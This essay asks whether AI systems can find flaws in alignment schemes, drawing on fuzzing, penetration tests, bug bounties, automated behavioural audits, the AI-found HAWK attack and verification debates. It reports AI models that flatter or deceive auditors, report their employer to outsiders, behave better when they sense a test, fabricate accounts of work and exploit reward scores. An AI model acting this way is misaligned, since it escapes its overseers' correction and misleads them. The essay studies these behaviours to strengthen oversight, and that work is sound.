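Random changes alone rarely reach code deep in a program, according to AFL's documentation. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with a particular sequence of four bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at all four is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte makes it run a little further, and the fuzzer keeps the file that caused this. The fuzzer then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in total.

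AFL++, a successor to AFL, often runs more than 1,000 inputs per second, and its *Afl Fuzz Approach* says to expect most jobs to take days or weeks. At 1,000 inputs per second, a fuzzer runs about 600 million inputs in a week, and people only have to look at the ones that crash the program.

Most parts of the loop have a plausible counterpart in a search for failures of ARC's vault scheme:

| Part of the loop | In fuzzing | For the vault scheme |
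|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Ordinary files | Known failure stories, such as the human simulator |
| Mutation | Change some bytes | Change one feature of a story, such as how the predictor works |
| Execution | Run the program | Work out which reporter training would favour |
| Coverage feedback | Keep files that reach new code | Keep stories that challenge a new assumption or step |
| Alarm | The program crashes | ? |

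The crash is hard to replace because it reveals a failure without human judgement. But many software errors don't cause a crash, so testers add checks that stop the program when, for example, it uses memory it has already freed, breaks a rule the testers wrote, or gives a different output from another version given the same input. Testers can add such a check for any failure they can define precisely enough for a program to detect.

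A builder could do this for a small simulated vault. The simulation tracks the diamond's location, so a program can check the reporter's answers. The alarm should go off when the reporter gives a wrong answer even though the predictor has computed the right one, but only if the reporter's training loss, including any penalties, is no higher than an honest reporter's. Without the loss condition, the search would mostly return reporters that training would never produce. An alarm wouldn't prove that training produces the bad reporter, but the worst-case standard doesn't require that proof.

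For a future AI in the real world, nobody has a simulation to compare the answers with, so a person or another AI has to judge each story. Software testers have a similar problem with logic bugs, where the code runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI has been particularly useful for finding these bugs because it is getting better at understanding what the code is for. However, an AI's suspicion that something is wrong is weaker evidence than a crash.

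The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, therefore required AI systems to prove that a program had a flaw by submitting an input that made it crash or otherwise misbehave. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Most teams combined fuzzers with language models. The models wrote short scripts that generated inputs, and the fuzzers mutated those inputs and recorded which code each one reached. Even a model's failed attempts to trigger a flaw were useful as seeds for the fuzzers. A breaker could likewise save failure stories that don't quite work and vary them later.

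In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $152 for each successful submission, not including the cost of building the systems.

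### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to try to break into its systems. Both sides first agree on the scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack, and on the rules of engagement. These rules cover which techniques the testers can use and when, what they must do with any private data they find, whom they should call if something breaks, and when they have to stop. Afterwards, the testers write a report with evidence for each flaw, steps for repeating the attack, an estimate of its severity, and a suggested repair. A good report also lists what the testers tried without success and what they had no time to examine.

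The two sides often also agree on a goal, such as reading a file the organisation has put on a protected machine. If the testers can produce its contents, nobody has to argue about whether they got in. For the vault, the goal could be to make the reporter's output indicate that the diamond is there when the simulation has moved it.

The scope of a search for failures would be one exact version of the alignment scheme, with its assumptions and threat model. Because the AI breaker might be untrustworthy, the rules of engagement would have to specify whether it can run code or use the internet, how much it can spend, and who may read its output. In DARPA's contest, for example, each system ran in an isolated network and could reach only the contest's server, the language models and the software it needed to build the programs.

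An AI's report is harder to rely on, since an AI can write a convincing account of work it never did. When Chen and colleagues let AI agents develop training methods, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training began. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the results. A monitoring model also compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two didn't match. Researchers could similarly require an AI breaker to commit to a counterexample, and to the result that would refute it, before anyone runs an experiment.

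### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. The company making the offer usually asks for a reproducible demonstration, meaning steps or an input that its staff can use to make the flaw appear. To triage the reports, the staff try to reproduce each one, reject those that are false, out of scope or already known, and grade the rest by severity. The grade depends on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily, and it largely determines the payment. According to DARPA, payments range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

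Grading takes judgement even when the demonstration is a crash. AFL's documentation warns that determining whether an attacker could exploit a crash can take a lot of work.

Prizes are easiest to run when a program can check the entries. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered money for breaking small versions of the McEliece encryption scheme. It published public keys, and contestants had to find the matching secret keys. The institute labelled each puzzle by the difficulty of solving it by brute force, and the hardest one solved by the deadline in May 2024 was labelled 83. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports solving five harder puzzles with a method that came out of experiments with AI. One of them, labelled 252, took about six minutes on a laptop. These solutions show that a prize can go unclaimed even though a better method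 could win it. They don't show that the standard version of McEliece is weak, because all five puzzles had unusual settings that suited the method.

DARPA's contest had to discourage false reports without making the teams too cautious. It reduced a system's score by only 6% if half of its submissions were wrong, and by 13% if 60% were. It also tested triage directly by sending the systems 13 security alerts, five of them false, and asking which were valid. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project for finding and repairing real flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000.

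ARC's contest for the vault problem paid people for proposing alignment schemes, whereas a bug bounty would pay people for breaking them. The severity of a counterexample could depend on how bad the outcome is, how many other schemes fail in the same way, and how many extra assumptions the counterexample needs. Triage would remove duplicates, which could be as numerous as in ARC's contest.

Demonstrating the flaw is the difficult part here too. If the builder pays for any story that a reviewer finds convincing, people and AI systems will learn to write convincing stories. False AI-written reports already burden software projects. A bounty would probably work best for the parts of a scheme that someone can run, such as the simulated vault.

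### Automated audits of trained models

The closest existing equivalent for AI is the automated behavioural audit, in which one AI system looks for bad behaviour in another. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. For example, the target model might work for a fictional company and come across evidence of fraud in the company's files. An auditor model then plays the users and invents the files, tools and results that the target sees. If a conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

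Petri tests many situations quickly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) reported results for 181 seed instructions. Two auditors used each seed on every target model, which produced 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored all of them. People still provide the coverage feedback by reading transcripts, rewriting seeds that led to unrealistic scenes, and thinking of situations that nobody has covered.

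The judge does the job that a crash does in fuzzing, but its scores depend on what someone considers bad behaviour. For example, in some tests, models tried to report their employer to outsiders. Anthropic thinks this could prevent harm in principle but is generally inappropriate for current models, which often misunderstand what they see. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. The overall scores also depend on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave, so Anthropic considers them meaningful mainly for comparing models.

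A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. They also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that the models missed them. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic has handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

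Petri can't test a written scheme, because it needs a model that responds. Chen and colleagues' agents had to turn each method into a program that trained a small model for about half an hour. Petri then audited the models trained with the best methods. Those models behaved better than untreated ones on almost every fault, and so did larger models that received the same training. Because these results cover only particular models, they can't rule out that the same method would fail on a model capable enough to deceive the auditor.

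A bad audit doesn't necessarily refute the scheme either, since the programmers may have implemented it wrongly. Cryptographers also distinguish flaws in a design from mistakes in implementing it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found coding mistakes in several cryptographic programs. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had also found flaws in cryptographic designs. Finding a design flaw is much closer to finding a counterexample to an alignment scheme.

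### The fall of HAWK

One of the designs was HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Web browsers use such signatures to check that a site is genuine. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes that would resist quantum attacks.

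HAWK was fast and had short signatures. After more than a year of evaluation, NIST (2024) sent it and 13 other candidates to a second round. After another 18 months, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) included HAWK in its list. But HAWK relied on a fairly new assumption about which mathematical problems are hard, and NIST asked for more analysis of it.

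In June 2026 four researchers published an apparent attack on HAWK. They conjectured that an attacker could calculate its secret key in polynomial time, in which case longer keys could not keep it safe. Their argument relied on four assumptions they had not yet tested. Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with help from AI models. The part under test succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 on a version twice as large. It failed because one assumption was false, so the attack was a spurious counterexample.

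Anthropic had meanwhile found a real attack. A researcher set up a group of Mythos Preview agents with mathematical software and access to published papers. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents looked into the idea that led to the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it did. The agents took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, which cost roughly $100,000.

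The attack calculates a working secret key from the public key. It roughly halves a number that largely determines how hard this is, but the total work does not fall as far as its square root, which "half the key strength" might suggest. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis estimate that the number of basic operations falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one proposed key size and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other. Both totals are still far beyond any computer, though the first is a reduction of about four trillion times.

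HAWK's designers also published a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, for people to attack. Anthropic's program breaks it in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The program then signs a message with the key it found and checks the signature with the standard software. A valid signature serves as evidence of the break, as a crash does for a bug in fuzzing, because anyone can run the program and check the result.

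Anthropic's other main result that month, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, had no such test. The attack would still take far too long to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but HAWK would then have been too inefficient to compete with other schemes. A scheme for ARC's vault can also fail by being too slow.

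Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, and the model found such a symmetry. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only a modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI can complete an attack that experts have nearly worked out, but weaker evidence that it can find a new line of attack on its own.

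### Why cryptographers invite attacks

Cryptographers need public attacks because they can't prove that a scheme like HAWK is secure. They can prove that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem, but they can't prove that the problem is hard. Their main evidence is that capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Failed attacks by a scheme's own designers are weaker evidence, because designers may overlook the same things when testing the scheme as when designing it.

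NIST therefore publishes the candidates and asks everyone to attack them. Its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025) asks for errors in the specifications and security proofs as well as attacks, and says that earlier attacks helped NIST choose between schemes and correct mistakes in those it adopted. In *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Suhl (2023) announced a working attack on a candidate called EHTv3 and shared the code. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Both attacks were found while the schemes were still under review, when a break does the least damage.

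Builders of alignment schemes could copy the practice of publishing a weak version for others to attack. Anthropic used one such version, HAWK-256, to demonstrate a flaw that would have taken an impossible amount of computing to exploit at full size. The builder of a reporter scheme could similarly publish a small vault with a simple predictor, as long as they explained which failures there would also count against the full scheme.

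A record of failed attacks is weak evidence of security if few people tried or they weren't thorough. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The attack on HAWK used well-known tools that nobody had previously applied thoroughly enough. Most alignment schemes have had far fewer attackers than HAWK and no comparable public review. Even many years without a successful attack are now weaker evidence of security if nobody has tried to break the scheme with a strong AI.

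## Whether breaking a scheme is easier than building one

HAWK got through two rounds of public review before AI agents broke it in about 60 hours. If breaking a scheme generally takes much less ability than building one, people could get good counterexamples from an AI that is too weak to design a good scheme or to fool them with a bad one. Complexity theory, which compares how hard problems are, gives some support to the idea that breaking is easier. Alignment researchers disagree about how much of that support applies to their field.

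### The formal picture

Let d be a design, s a situation, and fail(d, s) a test that returns "yes" if the design gives a bad result in that situation. (This is the opposite of the test φ in program synthesis.) A design is sound if it doesn't fail in any situation. Suppose the test runs quickly and a short description can specify any situation.

For example, if 20 yes-or-no choices specify a design and 30 yes-or-no facts specify a situation, there are about a million designs and a billion situations. The last column of the table shows how long each task could take on a computer that tries every possibility at a million tests per second.

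| Task | What it requires | Class | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reported failure | Compute fail(d, s) once | P | A millionth of a second |
| Break a design | Find one s in which d fails | NP | 18 minutes |
| Certify a design | Confirm that d fails in no s | coNP | 18 minutes |
| Build a sound design | Find a d that fails in no s | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | 36 years |

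Strictly, the classes contain yes-or-no questions:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is data that lets someone confirm the answer by a short, mechanical check. For "Does d ever fail?", the certificate is a situation in which it fails.
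- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a certificate. "Is d sound?" is one of them, because a failing situation proves that the answer is no.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions such as "Is there a d that works in every s?" Here even the right d isn't a certificate, because someone still has to confirm that it works in every s.

Most computer scientists believe that these classes differ. If P and NP were the same, there would be fast methods for all four tasks.

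The classes describe how the work grows in the hardest cases. With 100 facts per situation instead of 30, searching for one failure could take 40 million billion years, but checking a reported failure would take hardly any longer than before. Most designs are easier to break than that. If a design fails in one situation out of a thousand, someone who tries situations at random will need about a thousand tries on average. Breaking a design gets harder as the builder removes the common failures, because the remaining ones are rarer and the breaker comes closer to having to search every situation.

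A perfect breaker would also make building much easier. It could answer what Jha and Seshia call correctness queries, so the builder could submit designs until one passed.

### What the picture leaves out

Nobody can yet compute fail(d, s) for an alignment scheme. One reply in the discussion of alignment researcher John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) compares this kind of problem to buying a fridge, where the buyer can't write a formula that is true only of the fridge that best serves their long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of the buyer wouldn't help, because neither what people say nor what they choose shows exactly what they value.

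The reply concludes that most real problems are outside NP. Another commenter says this misdiagnoses the problem. Complexity classes sort exact questions by how much computation they need, and "Which fridge is best for me?" isn't exact yet, so no amount of computation would settle it. The same is true of "Does the reporter know that the diamond is gone?"

People can replace the missing test with an approximate one, such as a human rater or an AI judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a good verifier's verdicts must track the truth, that checking an answer must take far less work than producing it, and that a system trained to pass the verifier must not be able to do so with false claims. The paper finds such verifiers only where a proof, a running program or the rules of a game can settle whether an answer is correct.

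It also simulates selection with a weaker test. Picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gives about half the improvement that a perfect test would. That would be quite useful, but the simulation doesn't include a system that learns to exploit the score. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training against a fixed reward model kept raising the score, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

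The formal picture also leaves out claims that a scheme usually works, which depend on how many situations it fails in. Computer scientists generally believe that such exact counts are hard even to verify, since a list of a thousand failures doesn't rule out another.

Building may be easier than this picture suggests, because a builder can choose a design that is easy to analyse. In the earlier problem, c = 100 clearly satisfies x(10 − x) ≤ c for every x from 0 to 10, because neither factor is more than 10. Similarly, an AI that never does anything would be easy to certify, but it would be useless. The goal in the earlier problem was to find the least c, and ARC likewise asks for a scheme that costs little more than the unaligned system it replaces.

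The more usefulness the builder has to give up for this freedom, the less it helps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the known hardness results make a general procedure for certifying alignment unlikely, but don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### The halting example

Many people take the belief that P and NP differ as evidence that verifying a solution is generally easier than finding one. Wentworth disputed this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so a difference between P and NP would show at most that verification is easier than generation for problems where verification is easy.

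His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Generating one is trivial, since anyone can write a program that prints a word and ends. But verifying that a program halts is impossible in general, because no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that a pile of sand would have made the same point. You can easily make a pile more than 6 inches tall by aiming for 12 inches, but checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". Whoever asked for the pile can request a taller one instead of checking. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an obscure one can say "try again".

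Other commenters objected that Wentworth's generator had left out the proof. One gave the example of a number made by multiplying two enormous primes. Someone given only that number will find it very hard to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, but the check is easy if they are also given the primes. Another commenter showed that if you can choose any valid system of proof, checking an answer is never harder than generating it. This is because the checker can run the generator, although that saves no work.

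Wentworth answered that the customer may not notice that anything is wrong. An adversary would look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. He thought people find it easier to review papers than to write them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful.

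Christiano then said that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He asked for an example of a hole that is really hard to confirm. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth said that if holes were hard to confirm, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of examples was very weak evidence that they don't exist. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He added that in software, someone who can't explain a hole can still prove it exists by attacking the system.

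Anthropic's 2026 attack on a weakened version of AES is closer to what Christiano asked for. Researchers couldn't confirm the attack just by running it, and a failure story about a future AI system can't be run either. They eventually confirmed the attack, but checking it took them longer than the AI had taken to find it.

### Some flaw, every flaw or no flaw

Much of this argument conflates three claims: that finding some flaw is easy, that finding every flaw is easy, and that recognising a sound scheme is easy.

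In the formal picture, the breaker's task is to find some flaw. This is probably easy for most new alignment schemes, judging by how many entries in ARC's contest failed in ways that ARC already knew about. Those failures are little evidence of how easy it is to find a flaw in a scheme whose builder has already dealt with the known ones.

Finding every flaw in a scheme means listing them all, and both people and AI systems can leave out items they would recognise if shown them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about language models that write the standards for a task. Applying a standard to a given answer requires only recognition, but writing down everything the standard should accept requires recall, and the models silently omit some of it. An AI that correctly judges each flaw you suggest may therefore still give you an incomplete list.

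Anyone who could find every flaw in a scheme could easily recognise a sound one, because they would find none. But people can sometimes recognise a sound scheme without that ability, as with the one-line argument for c = 100. They need a proof, or some other reason that covers situations nobody has thought of.

Wentworth and Christiano disagree less about flaws than their essays suggest. In a later exchange with Carlsmith, Wentworth wrote that he can usually verify an AI's claim that a particular thing is missing from a paper, but not its claim that nothing is missing. His dispute with Christiano is largely about whether people can safely rely on work in which nobody has found a flaw.

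### How far everyday experience carries over

Leike thinks that evaluation is much easier than generation in most fields, and gives a long list of examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well themselves. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. (Seeing whether it is secure is another matter.)

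Leike uses the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as evidence that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, which is stronger evidence.

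Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements at home, and many supplements don't contain what their labels promise.

Wentworth believes that most products are more like the supplements. He expects that if he studied almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't know to look for, and he expects the same of alignment work that people delegate to AI. One commenter, however, reports mostly discovering clever features when reading about popular products. Wentworth also sees a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work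 by default.

He also argues that only a tiny share of the ten-page documents people would accept as good alignment schemes are actually good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. Christiano pointed out that this also applies to documents by human researchers, who nevertheless produce some good work. Christiano agreed that fooling people is easier than doing the work when the review is short, but he thought that doing good work soon becomes easier in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes. An AI breaker could be one of those critics.

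Leike doesn't expect people to judge every scheme correctly. In discussing his plan, he said that when people decide which schemes to accept, precision (the share of accepted schemes that are sound) matters much more than recall (the share of sound schemes that people accept). Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 schemes, of which ten are sound. A strict reviewer who accepts just one sound scheme can use it and ask for more proposals. A lenient reviewer who accepts all ten sound schemes and 1% of the rest ends up with about twenty, half of them unsound, and asking for more proposals won't fix that.

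For an AI breaker, precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. Recall now matters more than precision. To keep people from accepting unsound schemes, the breaker must find at least one fatal flaw in each of them, but it needn't find every flaw, and people can tolerate some false alarms. Leike thought people were unlikely to reach this standard on their own. He was more hopeful about people with AI help, who only need to be better at evaluating schemes than at generating them.

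Leike warned that if alignment schemes are no easier to evaluate than to generate, even a human who found a good one would struggle to convince anybody. Wei Dai, a programmer who has worked on cryptography and written about AI safety for many years, expects the opposite problem, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Even if people learn to distrust such arguments and keep looking for flaws, they still have to decide when to stop looking and run the system.

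Christiano found it obvious that recognising a good encryption scheme or a good attack is easier than inventing one. Wei Dai replied that cryptographers spent decades learning what attacks a good scheme has to withstand, and he guessed that designing AES itself took about 10% as much effort. Even then, nobody could prove that AES was secure. On this view, judging one more scheme is easy only because of that earlier work, and alignment researchers have hardly begun theirs.

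### Experiments, proofs and arguments

These positions conflict less if each applies to a different kind of research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can test empirical research with experiments and check formal research with mathematics. They can evaluate what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, because they have neither experiments nor mathematics to rely on when they need to decide. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

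Leike's case is strongest for empirical research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that several areas of alignment now have useful measures of progress, including automated audits of released models. But he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much work in 2025. Bowkis and colleagues define fuzzy tasks as those without clear criteria for success, and find them within work that looks precise. For example, someone who tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and decide what the model's actions mean. Leike still thinks automated research can succeed, partly because people should be able to understand what an AI researcher of roughly human ability is doing.

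Christiano's argument is strongest for formal research, where a proof can be far easier to recognise than to find. He places alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields that rest on complicated judgements, and expects its branches to differ a lot. Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers there have found precise formulations of the things they study, which alignment researchers haven't. Christiano replies that a good formulation is also easier to recognise than to find.

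Wentworth's worry applies even to experiments, if nobody knows what to look for. He looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. Repeating the experiments would probably have produced the same two numbers. He thinks the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, so the researchers who reported it had measured the wrong thing. Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably test this explanation once someone had suggested it. An AI breaker could be useful in the same way, by naming a hidden assumption that people could then test.

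Wei Dai's warning matters most for conceptual research, where a bad argument can persist indefinitely. He lists the need for philosophically competent AI in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he adds that company leaders and governments may deploy an AI despite an unsolved problem if they can't see or understand the problem. So if the people in charge can't follow a valid counterexample, it could fail to stop them from using a dangerous scheme.

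Carlsmith counts ARC's work on ELK as conceptual research, along with criticism of any scheme that nobody can test yet. Most failure stories therefore belong to the kind of research people have been worst at judging. He sees one encouraging sign in philosophy, where people disagree about the big questions but agree reasonably well on whether an objection is forceful. If the same is true of alignment, researchers may be able to judge a counterexample to a scheme even when they can't agree about the scheme.

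## How well current AI systems find flaws in research and alignment methods

Even if people can recognise a forceful objection to a scheme, an AI breaker still has to find one. Researchers have measured how well AI finds flaws in exam answers, computer programs, charity research and image classifiers, but they have hardly tested it on alignment schemes. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. In 2024 OpenAI trained critic models on model-written code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs.

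### Errors that experts had marked

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes both studies and introduces five datasets for testing models on harder material. Two contain solutions to mathematics and science problems, one contains answers to medical exam questions, and one contains short programs. The fifth contains arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. Experts checked the errors in each dataset. Some were mistakes a model had made on its own, and others were planted by people or models. For one of the science datasets, experts reworked wrong solutions until they might fool a non-expert with internet access.

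The models had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, how. The table shows how often the best of five models named the same flaw as the experts who had marked it, and how often other experts did.

| Where the flaw was | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 66% |
| Arguments about law | 59% | 82% |
| Arguments about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Arguments about Lojban | 87% | 72% |
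| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 60% | 61% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 26% | 24% |

The doctors' 34% may undercount the real flaws they found. Doctors often disagreed about these questions, and someone who named a different flaw from the original reviewer got no credit, even if the flaw was real.

Experts were clearly ahead only on Lojban, possibly because the models had seen little of it in training. A new alignment scheme would be similarly unfamiliar. The last row is also relevant to alignment, because a builder can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. People were as bad as models at finding such flaws. For most of these arguments, only one of the two programmers who first reviewed them had noticed anything wrong.

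A breaker that calls everything flawed would catch every flawed solution, so its verdicts on correct solutions matter too. On the reworked science problems, OpenAI's o3-mini called 96% of the flawed solutions flawed, but also 45% of the correct ones. There were equal numbers of each, so about a third of the solutions it called flawed were correct. It named the same error as the experts in only 62% of the flawed solutions. On the medical questions, o3-mini missed 22% of the flawed answers but called none of the 62 correct ones flawed. A model's precision in one field is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another, and may not carry over to alignment schemes.

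All five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and were already old when Recchia and colleagues published the work at a conference in March 2026. Current models would probably score higher, so the figures are better evidence of which flaws are hard to find than of how many an AI would find today.

### GiveWell's trial

In real research, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so people can only count how many of an AI's critiques turn out to be useful. GiveWell, an organisation that researches and funds global health programmes, did this for six of the areas it funds. One AI summarised recent studies. A second used the summary and GiveWell's own analysis to generate 20 to 30 possible critiques, then returned the 15 that seemed newest and most important.

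About 85% of the critiques either misunderstood GiveWell's work or were unlikely to change its conclusions. Four or five months later, GiveWell's rough guess was that the share of relevant critiques had risen to about 30%, but it hadn't repeated the trial to check.

The number of useful critiques rose from about two to four or five of the 15 for each programme. Researchers spent around 75 minutes reviewing each programme's output, so even at the lower rate they found a useful critique for every half hour or so of reading, though following it up took more time.

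One of the AI's useful critiques was that patients treated for syphilis might catch it again from untreated partners. The AI helped most on topics with studies GiveWell hadn't yet read, and added little on mosquito nets, which GiveWell had already reviewed thoroughly. It often included numbers in its critiques, such as a 15–25% loss of cost-effectiveness, without a solid basis. It also couldn't identify which of its critiques were useful, so people had to sort them.

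An AI breaker might be useful in the same way to someone who has just thought of an alignment scheme and doesn't know that a similar one has already failed. It might be much less useful for a scheme that many people have already tried to break. The trial doesn't show what fraction of the flaws in GiveWell's research the AI found, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Attacks that a program can check

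People have much less to review when a program can check whether an attack works, as it can for attacks on image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have published many defences against this, and others have since shown that more than thirty of them don't work.

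Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* from such defences. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

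The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course's defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the course's defences and 30% of the real ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the course's defences (75%) but only 13% of the real ones. Comparing the two models on the course alone would therefore have missed most of the difference between them.

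The course's defences came from the same literature as the real ones, so the gap seems to come mainly from the code. Carlini and colleagues recorded where another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck on the 51 real implementations:

1. It got 31 of them to run in the form that an attack needs.
2. For 22, it could calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output.
3. For 13, it carried out a simple attack that uses this calculation once.
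4. It broke 11 with an attack that repeats the calculation many times.

Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first step, before it attacked anything. None of the models tested at that stage broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

An alignment scheme on paper may be easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to get old code running. But the attacker also can't measure progress, whereas the agent attacking a classifier can check the classifier's accuracy after each attempt and keep whatever lowers it.

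These scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Since then, AI agents have designed more effective attacks on language models than the published ones, and have broken HAWK. In October 2026, a model that was allowed many attempts also found weaknesses in a safety screen for training data. In all these cases, the AI could test its attempts automatically.

### Building with a score

Automatic scores also help AI systems that build alignment methods. In an August 2026 study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small model. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model's test results and perfect results. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking.

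The 28 experienced researchers had submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A method scored zero unless it improved results on every one of the three to five tests for its fault.

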